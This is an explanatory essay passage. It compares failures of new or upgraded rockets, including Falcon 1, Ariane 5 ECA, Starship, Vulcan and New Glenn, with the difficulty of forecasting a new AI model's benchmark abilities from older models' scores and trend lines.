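SpaceX's Falcon 1 was tiny by comparison. Its first two flights had failed, and its third, on 2 August 2008, used a new version of the first-stage engine. The old engine was protected by a lining that burned away in flight. In the new one, fuel ran through channels in the walls to cool them. Some of this fuel remained after shutdown, burned with leftover oxygen and produced a little thrust.

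According to *Collision between rocket stages doomed Falcon 1* (Clark, 2008), the stages separated a second and a half after the shutdown command. Pushers moved them apart, but leftover thrust drove the first stage back into the second. They collided just as the second stage's engine was starting, and hot gas blew back and damaged the base of that stage.

SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, said in a statement published by SatNews (2008) that the pressure in the engine at that moment was about 10 pounds per square inch. The air at the company's test site in Texas has a pressure of 14.5 pounds per square inch. The effect barely registered on the test stand because the air held back most of the gas, but there is no air in space to do this.

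SpaceX had expected some leftover thrust and allowed time for it, but not enough. Musk said that one more second between shutdown and separation would have saved the flight. During an extra second of coasting, a rocket loses at most about 10 metres per second to gravity, out of the nearly 7,800 it needs for orbit, so a longer delay would have slowed it very little. The company changed one timing setting, and the fourth flight reached orbit in September 2008.

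There was an earlier warning here too. The Space Review points out that the Atlas and Thor rockets had run into the same problem about 40 years before. A team that knew this history still wouldn't have known how long the new engine's thrust would last, but it would have had a good reason to ask.

Musk considered it good news that the fault had appeared on Falcon 1 rather than on the much larger Falcon 9, whose first stage would use nine of the same engines. Finding such faults early is a benefit of flying a smaller system first, but the owners of the satellites on board still lost them. The collision also kept SpaceX from finding out whether it had fixed the main fault of the second flight, in which liquid oxygen sloshing in a tank had upset the steering.

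### Ariane 5 ECA and the loads that nobody had fully defined

Ariane 5 ECA was a more powerful version of Ariane 5, with a new main engine, Vulcain 2, and the ability to carry 10 tonnes. It was lost on its first flight, Flight 157, on the night of 11 December 2002. It was carrying Hot Bird 7, a communications satellite, and Stentor, which the French space agency had built to test new technology, and both were lost (Holmes, 2003).

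The countdown and early ascent were normal. The first sign of trouble appeared in the engine's cooling system 96 seconds into the flight, and a major steering disturbance began at 178 seconds, according to ESA's *Arianespace releases initial information on Flight 157* (2002). Coolant had leaked from the tubes that formed the nozzle wall. The nozzle overheated and came apart, the thrust became lopsided, and the rocket went out of control.

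An inquiry board concluded that two problems had probably combined to destroy the nozzle. Cracks in the cooling tubes made the nozzle hotter, and engineers had not fully defined the loads the engine would experience in flight. *Arianespace Flight 157* (2003), a press release on the board's findings reprinted by Times Higher Education, adds that the loads they had not accounted for would be hard to simulate on the ground.

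If testers don't know all the loads a nozzle will face, it can pass every test and still fail in flight, and repeating the tests doesn't help. For flight 501, the project had the planned trajectory but failed to use it. Nobody had the full set of loads for flight 157, so that failure was more excusable but also harder to prevent.

The older Vulcain 1 engine, whose nozzle had differently shaped cooling tubes and different stiffeners, had flown successfully 12 times. The board found no weakness in it and wanted its lessons applied to the new nozzle. It still asked for a thorough re-examination of the old nozzle, including detailed modelling of its behaviour in flight. This was sensible, because 12 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The board also asked engineers to look for ways to reproduce the measured flight loads on the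 ground.

### Four kinds of failure

These failures had different causes, and so they call for different precautions.

| Kind of failure | Examples | Most useful precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Testable on the ground, but nobody ran the test | The N1's first launch; flight 501 | Run the real equipment together before launch |
| Interaction of the whole rocket | The N1's roll; pogo on the Saturn V | Test at full scale, then fly with many sensors |
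| Flight conditions that are hard to reproduce | Saturn V's igniter lines; Falcon 1's leftover thrust; Ariane 5 ECA's nozzle | Imitate them as closely as possible and leave wide margins |
| A fault in one copy | Saturn V's crossed wires | Inspect and test every unit |

A fault in a single strut also destroyed a Falcon 9 in 2015. Scientific American's *SpaceX Rocket Explosion Likely Caused by Faulty Strut, Musk Says* reports that every Falcon 9 had hundreds of these struts, and investigators believed just one had snapped. If the design was sound and that strut was weak, testing the design more thoroughly would not have helped.

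The categories overlap. Ariane 5 ECA's nozzle had cracks and was also under unexpected loads. The N1's pump explosions could belong in the first or last row of the table, depending on whether every pump had the weakness or only a few. The Saturn V's igniter line failure seems to belong with those caused by flight conditions that are hard to reproduce, although engineers reproduced the conditions within months by using a vacuum chamber. They had lacked a reason to run that test more than the means. Before a failure, engineers often can't tell whether a condition is impossible to reproduce or whether nobody has thought of reproducing it.

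Older and weaker rockets gave some warning of two of these failures. Titan II had suffered from pogo, and Atlas and Thor from leftover thrust, so engineers could have known that both were possible, but not how strong the effects would be on a new design. The N1's roll came without such warning, because nobody had foreseen what the merged exhaust of 30 engines would do. The 12 good flights of Vulcain 1 did not reveal the weakness of Vulcain 2's nozzle either.

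Earlier failures were therefore more informative than earlier successes. To learn from them, an engineer has to check whether the new design could bring back each old failure, perhaps in a stronger form. On the Saturn V and Falcon 1, people either skipped this check or got it wrong.

### Causes of failure in 795 American launches

Four famous cases can't show how common each kind of failure is. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) examined 795 orbital launches by American rockets, including those of the multinational company Sea Launch, from 1980 to 2015. In 52 of them, or 6.5 per cent, an error in the launch vehicle kept a payload from reaching its proper orbit as planned, or damaged it on the way. Thirty-one of these flights never delivered their payload to orbit.

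| Cause | Share of the 52 flights | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Process, such as errors in manufacturing, assembly, inspection, repair or software | 48% | 25 |
| Design, including flight conditions that engineers had not understood | 35% | 18 |
| Unknown | 11% | 6 |
| Weather | 6% | 3 |

Go and colleagues sorted the failures by what investigators recommended afterwards. They counted the cause as process if the main recommendation was to change a procedure, and as design if it was to change the rocket. Some failures could have fit either category, but they gave each only one label.

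Conditions new to the rocket therefore explain only part of the record. Even if they caused every design failure, they would account for only about a third of the 52 failures, and some design failures were probably plain mistakes unrelated to unfamiliar conditions. But the process category includes software errors, so a failure like flight 501, in which old software was used on a new trajectory, might be counted there even though the new conditions were essential to it. The true share could be somewhat above or below a third.

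This share is probably higher on first flights. Most of the 795 launches used rockets that had flown before, including 135 Space Shuttle launches. In Go's survey of 190 launches with the RL10 engine, misunderstood flight conditions caused fewer failures as experience grew, while procedural errors persisted. The survey of 795 launches doesn't report first flights separately, so it can't show how large the difference is.

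The large share of process errors also limits the comparison with AI. Each rocket is built separately, so a technician can fit a bad part to one and a good part to the next. A developer can copy an AI model exactly, so a model has no close equivalent of a weak strut. Someone can still give one copy the wrong instructions or too much access, which is more like crossing the wires on Apollo 6. But a flaw in the model itself is present in every copy, so checking the copies one at a time would not protect against it.

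Go and colleagues also recorded where each failure began and where it became obvious. Of the 23 failures that showed up in an engine or motor, only 10 started there. Nine started in the tanks, pipes and valves that supply propellant, three in the electronics and one in guidance. Seven of the 12 failures during separation or payload release also began in another system. Falcon 1's third flight fits this pattern, since the separation system worked but the engine's leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the second.

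Rust found in *Historic and Current Launcher Success Rates* that most failures among the world's established launchers began in the first stage, usually in its main engines, and that more than half came within three minutes of launch. All four N1s failed within the first two minutes, so their upper stages never fired in flight.

Design and process errors both occurred at a roughly constant rate over the survey's 36 years. Go and colleagues saw no obvious sign that American rockets as a group were maturing. They suspect this is because manufacturers kept changing parts and flight paths, so later rockets in a family were effectively different systems from earlier ones. The record of rockets that reached five flights suggests that individual designs can still become more reliable. But a manufacturer that keeps upgrading its rocket may introduce new faults about as fast as it removes old ones.

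## Starship, Vulcan and New Glenn: upgrades and late failures

SpaceX has launched Starship 15 times since April 2023 and redesigned it twice, so its record is a good test of whether upgrades introduce new faults as fast as engineers remove old ones. Two other large American rockets, United Launch Alliance's Vulcan and Blue Origin's New Glenn, started much better. Both reached orbit on their first flights, but both had serious accidents in 2026.

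### Starship's flight record

Starship stands about 124 metres tall. Its first stage, the Super Heavy booster, has 33 Raptor engines that burn methane and oxygen, and its upper stage, which SpaceX calls the ship, has six. SpaceX wants to catch both stages with mechanical arms on the launch tower so that it can reuse them. On the first 13 flights, SpaceX aimed the ship just short of orbit so that it would come down even if its engines never restarted.

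In the table, a flight counts as a success if the ship finished its ascent and carried out most of its tasks in space, even if SpaceX lost a stage on the way down.

| Flight | Date | Version | Result | Main events and stated causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 April 2023 | 1 | Failure | Engines failed, and the rocket lost steering and spun |
| 2 | 18 November 2023 | 1 | Failure | A fire cut communications with the ship, and its safety system destroyed it |
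| 3 | 14 March 2024 | 1 | Success | Neither stage survived its descent |
| 4 | 6 June 2024 | 1 | Success | Both stages splashed down under control |
| 5 | 13 October 2024 | 1 | Success | First catch of a booster |
| 6 | 19 November 2024 | 1 | Success | Tower damage prevented a catch |
| 7 | 16 January 2025 | 2 | Failure | Strong vibration, then propellant leaks and fires in the ship |
| 8 | 6 March 2025 | 2 | Failure | Hardware failure in one of the ship's engines |
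| 9 | 27 May 2025 | 2 | Failure | A part in the ship's fuel tank failed, and the ship lost control in space |
| 10 | 26 August 2025 | 2 | Success | The ship released dummy satellites and splashed down on target |
| 11 | 13 October 2025 | 2 | Success | Similar to Flight 10 |
| 12 | 22 May 2026 | 3 | Success | One engine on each stage stopped early, and the booster missed its splashdown point |
| 13 | 24 July 2026 | 3 | Success | Some booster engines did not light for landing |
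| 14 | 28 September 2026 | 3 | Success | First orbit; one ship engine stopped early |
| 15 | 13 November 2026 | 3 | Success | Second orbit; SpaceX caught the ship but not the booster |

Starship failed on five of the 15 flights, and every failure came in the first two or three flights of a version. Flight 12 is a borderline case because both stages had engine trouble.

### A policy of accepting losses

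SpaceX flies early versions before it expects them to work fully, and fixes what breaks. Its main goal for Flight 1 was only to clear the launch pad. After the loss of Flight 7, it said that with such a test "success comes from what we learn". Scott Pace of George Washington University told Time that SpaceX's great advantage was a "hardware-rich environment", meaning many rockets to work with. He contrasted this with NASA's Space Launch System, which had flown once by then and costs more than $2 billion per launch. The idea is older than SpaceX. Nearly half of the Atlas boosters that NASA tested for its first orbital astronauts failed before it judged the rocket safe enough for people.

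Some of the damage is deliberate. SpaceX removed heat-shield tiles from several ships to test how they would hold up, and it brought the Flight 9 booster down at an unusually steep angle to find its limits. The booster exploded about a kilometre above the sea. The FAA had agreed in advance that such a loss would not need an investigation, according to The Space Review's *Starship setbacks and strategies* (2025), though the loss of the ship on the same flight did need one.

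Starship's failures also affected people outside SpaceX. Debris from Flight 7 fell over the Turks and Caicos Islands, and debris from Flight 8 forced airliners to divert, as Scientific American's *SpaceX's Ninth Starship Test Flight Delivers Mixed Results* recounts. The failures delayed the program too. SpaceX had hoped for as many as 25 Starship launches in 2025 and made five.

### Did version 2 undo the earlier progress?

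By the end of 2024, SpaceX could bring the ship down precisely in the Indian Ocean and catch the booster at the launch site. Flight 7 was the first with a version 2 ship, whose upgrades included changes to its structure and electronics. SpaceX lost the ship about eight and a half minutes after liftoff.

Five weeks later, SpaceX published its account, which Wall (2025) reports in *Explosion of Starship Flight 7 traced to fires in rocket's 'attic'*. The most probable cause was a "harmonic response several times stronger in flight than had been seen during testing", meaning that vibration built up at one of the ship's natural frequencies. This strained the propulsion hardware until propellant leaked into the "attic", an unpressurised space between the oxygen tank and the heat shield at the rear of the ship. The leak was too large for the vents, fires broke out, and all but one of the engines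 shut down. The ship's safety system destroyed it a few minutes after SpaceX lost contact. *FAA closes investigation into SpaceX Starship Flight 7 explosion* reports that the FAA accepted these findings.

SpaceX then fired the next ship's engines on the ground for 60 seconds, longer than usual. Based on the results, engineers changed the fuel lines to some of the engines, the propellant temperature and the target thrust. They also added vents and a system that flushes the attic with nitrogen. A longer firing before Flight 7 might have given some warning, though a ship clamped to a stand does not vibrate as it does in flight.

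Flight 8 failed at almost the same point in the ascent. According to *SpaceX reveals why its Starship Flight 8 Ship exploded*, the company blamed a hardware failure in one of the centre engines, which let propellants mix and ignite where they should not have. On Flight 9 the ship finished its ascent, but a gas diffuser that helps pressurise the main fuel tank had failed. Methane leaked into the nose, and the ship could not hold its orientation. In June 2025 another version 2 ship exploded on a test stand while crews were fuelling it. *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures* (Dinner, 2025) reports that the company traced the explosion to damage that inspectors had missed or could not have detected in a nitrogen pressure vessel.

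The flight counts alone are weak evidence that the upgrade was to blame. Version 1 failed on 2 of 6 flights and version 2 on 3 of 5. If the version made no difference, chance alone would make version 2 look at least that much worse about 39 per cent of the time. The evidence looks stronger from Flight 3 to Flight 9, when SpaceX had four successes with version 1 and then three failures with version 2. Chance would put all three failures on version 2 only one time in 35. But that stretch is hand-picked, because it leaves out version 1's two failures at the start and version 2's two successes at the end.

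The vibration on Flight 7 fits the idea of an upgrade undoing earlier reliability growth very well, since version 1 ships had completed four similar ascents without it. The other losses fit less well. One was caused by a damaged pressure vessel, a fault in a single ship rather than in the design, and SpaceX hasn't said that the Flight 8 engine failed because of anything new in version 2. The Space Review's *Back in the win column* (2025) mentions press speculation that vibration caused all three flight failures, but SpaceX maintained that the causes were different. The article also quotes an unnamed industry observer who thought SpaceX was making mistakes of a kind not seen since much earlier in the programme. If so, some of the trouble came from how the company built and checked its ships, which better data on the new design would not have fixed.

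The change to version 2 probably undid much of the ship's earlier reliability growth. It didn't undo the booster's, since SpaceX caught the boosters from both Flight 7 and Flight 8. The ship also had less growth to lose than the headlines suggested, because four successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Version 3 and its spare engines

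Version 3's first flight, on 22 May 2026, went better. It used a redesigned booster and ship, a new model of Raptor engine and a new launch pad. Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises "epic" Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026) reports that one booster engine shut down during the climb and several more failed to run properly during the burn to turn the booster back. One of the ship's engines also stopped early. The flight computer ran the other five for longer to compensate, and the ship released its satellite simulators and splashed down on target. SpaceX skipped a planned engine restart in space.

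The new engine was partly a response to the version 2 fires, and it removed most of the joints that could leak into the attic. An upgrade can therefore remove old faults as well as add new ones. Version 3 instead had trouble starting its engines and keeping them running.

SpaceX changed systems on both stages before Flight 13. The first launch attempt ended at ignition when four engines failed to start, and engineers then replaced six booster engines that worried them (Boyle, 2026, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*). The flight itself ended with a ship floating in one piece for the first time. On Flight 14, one of the ship's engines again stopped early, but the ship reached orbit and released 26 working satellites. Before committing the ship to orbit, controllers checked the engines they would need to bring it back (David, 2026, *SpaceX Report*). They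 then cut the mission short as a precaution.

On Flight 15 the ship released another 26 satellites. Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that the booster splashed down offshore rather than returning to the tower. But SpaceX caught the ship the next day, after it had spent about 22 hours in space.

All four flights succeeded despite a fairly high rate of engine failure. At least two of the 24 engines on the four ships, or one in 12, shut down early during ascent. If each engine fails independently at that rate, and a ship can lose one engine but not two, all six engines would work on 59 per cent of flights and exactly one would fail on 32 per cent. The ship would fail to complete its ascent on about 8 per cent of flights, compared with 41 per cent if it could not lose any engines.

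The spare engine makes the rocket much safer, but anyone who counts only completed missions will take a long time to notice that the engines are unreliable or have become worse. Similarly, if a developer uses a filter to block an AI model's bad outputs and counts only those that get through, the model can get much worse before the count changes.

A successful flight also supports only the claims that it tested. Starship's heat shield protected the ship well on Flight 13, but the retired NASA heat-shield engineer Dan Rasky afterwards called the current shield "a dead-end" for missions that need full and rapid reuse, as Lapointe (2026) reports in *Starship's Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13*. Protecting a ship once is much easier than being ready to do it again soon afterwards. SpaceX caught the ship on Flight 15, which gave engineers their first chance to examine one on land after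 a return from orbit, but the company has not yet flown any ship twice.

### Vulcan: four deliveries, then a loss

United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture that Boeing and Lockheed Martin formed in 2006, built Vulcan to replace its Atlas V and Delta rockets. Those older rockets had no total failures under ULA. Vulcan's first flight, in January 2024, also went well.

On Vulcan's second flight, later in 2024, a nozzle malfunctioned on one of the rocket's solid-fuel side boosters. The core stage made up for the lost thrust, and the payload reached its destination. The third flight went as planned. On the fourth, in February 2026, a nozzle malfunctioned again, and the core stage again compensated. Vulcan had delivered every payload, but only two of its four flights had gone as planned, according to Smith (2026) in *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails*.

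The US Space Force became reluctant to put its most valuable satellites on Vulcan and moved several launches to SpaceX. ULA grounded Vulcan for nine months after the fourth flight while it investigated, and improved the nozzles.

The fifth flight, ULA's first total loss, lifted off on 15 November 2026 with 40 internet satellites for Amazon. All six solid boosters worked normally, but the first stage delivered too little thrust from just after liftoff, so the rocket was too low and too slow when the stages separated. ULA's *Vulcan Leo 1 updates* (2026) explains that the upper stage performed well but could not make up the shortfall.

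Three days after the launch, ULA said that the two main engines had not received enough fuel and did not seem to be at fault themselves (Xinhua, *Preliminary review points to inadequate fuel supply in Vulcan rocket launch anomaly*, 2026). This finding was preliminary, and the search for the root cause was continuing (Wall, *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'*, 2026).

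### New Glenn: an explosion before the fourth flight

Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, moved more slowly than SpaceX. It spent about a decade on New Glenn, whose first launch slipped from 2020 to January 2025. The rocket reached orbit on that flight, in the same week that SpaceX lost Flight 7, but its first stage crashed into the Atlantic instead of landing on a barge.

On New Glenn's third flight, a leak of very cold fluid froze a hydraulic line in the upper stage. The engine did not produce the right thrust, and the rocket left its satellite in the wrong orbit. Blue Origin listed nine corrective actions, and the FAA cleared New Glenn to fly again on 22 May 2026.

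Six days later, the next New Glenn exploded on its pad as its engines were igniting for a static fire. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket explodes during prelaunch testing at Cape Canaveral* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that the satellites were still in another building. More than two months later, Blue Origin's chief executive, Dave Limp, said the explosion had begun at the main oxygen valve of one of the seven first-stage engines. Engineers had examined the recovered hardware and run many tests of the valve and of whole engines. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026) adds that the company would make small changes to the valve on existing engines.

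Vulcan uses a slightly different version of the same engine, the BE-4, and Blue Origin agreed to modify those engines too. One fault therefore affected two companies' rockets, which customers might have thought of as independent alternatives.

Launch statistics leave out this explosion and the loss of the version 2 Starship on SpaceX's test stand because neither happened during a launch. A rocket's flight record can therefore show fewer failures than its builders have experienced.

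### What a success can hide

New Glenn's oxygen valve is probably the best example here of a fault that successful flights concealed. Blue Origin is changing the valve on every engine, which suggests a weakness in the design and not just one bad part. If so, earlier engines had the same weakness. New Glenn's three flights and Vulcan's first four add up to 29 uses of a BE-4 engine. If a fault affects one use in 50, there is a 56 per cent chance that it will not appear in 29 uses. But New Glenn fires seven engines at once, so the same fault would affect about one firing in eight.

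Vulcan is a harder case. The nozzle fault was visible from the second flight, and the clean third flight may have made it look more fully fixed than it was. If the fault appeared on half of all flights, there would be a 50% chance of one good flight even if the repair had done nothing.

The estimated risk depends heavily on how an analyst treats such anomalies. Under the beta formula that reproduces Cross and Vesely's estimates for a new rocket, four successes in four flights put the risk of failure on the fifth at about 3 per cent. If the two nozzle malfunctions count as full failures, the risk is 42 per cent. A sensible estimate lies somewhere between, because the malfunctions were obvious warnings but the flights still delivered their satellites. A forecaster who recorded only "four out of four" would lack the information needed to make that estimate.

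Even so, counting the nozzle malfunctions would not have pointed anyone to the fuel supply. They were evidence that Vulcan was less mature than its deliveries suggested, but the fault that destroyed the mission was apparently elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the earlier successes hid this fault, since it may have been new on the fifth flight. Fuel-flow measurements from the first four flights could help settle that. If they show that the supply was already close to its limit, the successes did hide a danger.

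### New evidence for a new design

Starship's version 2 supports the rule that a changed design needs new evidence. Its version 3 shows that a changed design won't necessarily fail, and eight of the ten modified rockets that first flew between April 2025 and early December 2026 succeeded. But nobody can tell beforehand which upgrades will be harmless.

Investigators do not yet know why Vulcan ran short of fuel on its fifth flight, so this loss should not be counted for or against the rule. ULA had also been working on upgrades to Vulcan. It had prepared a new version of the upper stage for flights to low orbits, improved the solid boosters' nozzles and arranged for the changes to the engine valves. But the upper stage and solid boosters worked, and early findings indicate that the engines were not at fault.

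The new evidence also has to come from conditions that the change affects. Version 2's engineers had test data on vibration, but the vibration in flight was several times stronger than in those tests. More firings of the same kind might only have made them more confident in an estimate that was too low.

### The case for flying often

Defenders of SpaceX's approach can still argue that frequent flights are the quickest way to find and fix faults. Shana Diez, SpaceX's director of Starship flight reliability, credited Flight 10's success to lessons from the previous four vehicle losses and the work that followed. That success came just over seven months after SpaceX first lost a version 2 ship. Vulcan took nine months to fly again after its second nozzle malfunction, and ULA then lost the rocket to a different problem. Starship flew 15 times in its first 43 months, about once every three months,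 while Vulcan flew five times in 34 months.

The argument is strongest for faults like the Flight 7 vibration, which ground tests had badly underestimated. It is weaker for the diffuser that failed on Flight 9. Astronomy's *SpaceX dissects Starship issues ahead of Flight 10* reports that checks before the flight missed the weakness. But engineers later reproduced the failure at SpaceX's test site in Texas, and the new design has since passed tests equivalent to ten times its expected life. Engineers could probably have found the weakness without losing a ship.

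Flying again quickly does not always help. SpaceX launched Flight 8 49 days after losing Flight 7, before the FAA had closed its investigation, and lost another ship at nearly the same point in the flight. Starship also flew much more often than Vulcan and New Glenn, but it first reached orbit on its 14th flight, while both of them did so on their first. That comparison is a little unfair, because SpaceX deliberately kept Starship below orbit for three years and was attempting a harder design, with two reusable stages.

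SpaceX could learn this way because it had more rockets ready and, until Flight 14, no customer depended on the result. But the explosion in May, caused by a single faulty valve, damaged Blue Origin's only orbital launch pad, so the company could not fly, or learn anything more from flights, for the months it needed to rebuild.

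## Predicting a new AI model's abilities from older models

Vulcan had flown only four times before its fifth flight failed. AI developers have a much longer record, because they and outside testers have run dozens of earlier models on the same benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule). The scores follow patterns regular enough to forecast many of a new model's results, but the forecasts have been least reliable when developers changed how they train models.

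### Filling in a new model's scores

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) arranged public scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Fewer than a quarter of the cells were filled, and they wanted to predict the rest. In the parts of the table without gaps, two factors explained more than 90 per cent of the variation between models. The first is roughly general ability, since a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on nearly all of them. The second separates coding and long-document tasks from web search and competition mathematics.

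BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), which stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 90 to 95 per cent counts about as much as going from 50 to 68. It then predicts a missing score by adding the overall average, the model's and the benchmark's usual distances from that average, and a correction for what the model is unusually good or bad at.

Suppose older models average 50 per cent on test A and 30 per cent on test B, and a new model scores 68 per cent on A. If scores on the two tests are equally spread out, the uncorrected method adds the same 18 points to the average on B and predicts about 48 per cent.

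When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. But the method could use scores from models released after the one it was predicting, so they ran a stricter test on 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. They predicted each model's scores using only the scores of models released before it and one, five or ten of its own, chosen at random.

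| Model | Scores available | Median percentage error with 1 score revealed | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 22.9% | 11.8% | 5.1% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 11.6% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 23.4% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 21.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Median of all 27 | | 15.6% | 8.4% | 5.0% |

Part of this improvement is automatic, because the revealed scores count as predictions with no error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so once ten are revealed, the median error is the smallest of the errors on the 11 scores the method had to predict. For DeepSeek-R1, about two thirds of the real predictions were off by more than the 5.1 per cent in the table.

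Models with many scores provide a fairer test, since ten revealed scores are a small share of their total. For the three models with at least 65 scores (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), the error still fell by 45 to 69 per cent. So a few results from the new model greatly reduce the error, though by less than in the headline figures. The FAA's rule that a rocket's own results must enter the estimate after two flights rests on similar reasoning.

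All of these forecasts need at least one score from the new model, which must be finished before it can be tested. With a single score, the median error was about 9 points, but the median doesn't show how large the worst errors were. BenchPress needs an interval about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90 per cent of the time. On a test of a dangerous skill, 27 points could separate a model that usually fails from one that often succeeds.

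Predictions were also better when the table included recent models and at least one model with a pattern of scores very similar to the new model's. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their method can't reliably predict a model with no close neighbour. For a model clearly stronger than everything in the table, they recommend observational scaling laws, a different method that fits curves relating general ability to particular skills. This case matters most for first deployments, but their test covers little of it.

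### When the training method changed

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer separate them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other groups, tests whether the way a model solves easy problems predicts how well it will do on hard ones.

They grouped models by the half-year in which they were released and called a question easy if the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. A language model then compared pairs of correct answers to these easy questions and judged which answer in each pair showed more ability. The researchers knew how the older models had done on hard questions, so they could use these comparisons to forecast how the new models would do.

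For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline forecast. The baseline assumed that every new model would be as good as the average model of the previous half-year, which is easy to beat while models keep improving. An extended trend line would have been a harder baseline to beat. A more impressive result is that the errors were no larger for models far ahead of the best older one. But the advantage over the baseline was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity, not in science or mathematics.

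The method did worse on earlier periods. In four of ten tests on mathematics and science, it was no better than the baseline. The largest failure came in mathematics in early 2025, with the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The average squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models from that period and 6.20 for five reasoning models, which the judge placed 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On the simplest version of the scale, an error of that size means that a model forecast to solve half of a set of problems would have solved about 89 to 95 per cent of them.

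A change in training probably explains the failure. Developers had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and the models learned to try several approaches and check their work. This helps a lot on hard problems but makes little difference on easy ones, where a correct answer may look much the same as before. The judge's forecasts relied on a link between a model's answers to easy problems and its performance on hard ones that held for the older models, but the new training changed it.

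The researchers also hid the written reasoning from the judge, in case its unfamiliar style was causing the error. The error fell to 3.37, which was still far higher than for the ordinary models, and with so few models the drop could be chance. Ariane 5's engineers could have seen the danger by multiplying the old BH readings by five, but a forecaster in early 2025 didn't know the multiplier.

Mathematics forecasts beat the baseline again in late 2025, when the older models included reasoning models. They did not beat it in early 2026. Having examples of the new kind of model seems to improve the forecasts without making them dependable.

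### Breaks in the trend lines

Many forecasters take the simpler approach of plotting one measure of progress over time and extending the line. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In its early trend, this length doubled every seven months. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, four leading models from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached their task lengths one to three months ahead of that trend, which means they could complete tasks 10 to 35 per cent longer than predicted. These errors are modest, but all four are underestimates.

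The gap has since widened. By November 2026 METR estimated that task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times under the older trend.

Reasoning models seem to account for much of the acceleration in AI abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits straight and curved trends to four measures of ability and compares how well the two kinds of trend predict data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

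The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on a combined index of benchmarks roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not until late 2025. He suspects that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning at different times. If he is right, a forecaster could learn more about a company's next model from a rival that has already changed its training method than from the company's own past models. But his data are sparse and noisy, and others attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to AI agents that help with the research.

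The sharpest recent break in trend is in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in November 2026 and argued that developers should use such figures to compare models (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

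Two days later METR published an analysis of the data, which covers 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the earlier trend for nine months would have predicted a fall of about 0.017, while the later trend gives 0.117. The exact ratio is uncertain because two slopes and the date of the break were fitted to only 13 models, but the change is too large to overlook.

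The cause of the steep stretch is in dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep stretch shows OpenAI catching up, and a forecaster who extends it will predict too much progress. But the new rate could also last. The data points published so far fit both explanations, so a forecast for OpenAI's next model should allow for either slope.

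A perfect forecast of loss would still miss much of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss helps Anthropic forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), so someone tracking only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

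### The earlier debate over sudden abilities

Researchers argued about surprises of this kind before reasoning models existed. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which larger models had but smaller ones lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply. Some people worried that a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

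Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
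| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement on the single steps of a task looks like a sudden new ability to anyone who counts only finished tasks. Measuring the steps would let them predict it.

Later work mostly supported the view that abilities are more predictable than they first looked. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite a 2023 analysis of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks that had featured in the debate. In it, Ye and colleagues found that scores were more than 95 per cent predictable. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues, who developed observational scaling laws, found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that they could predict from weaker models.

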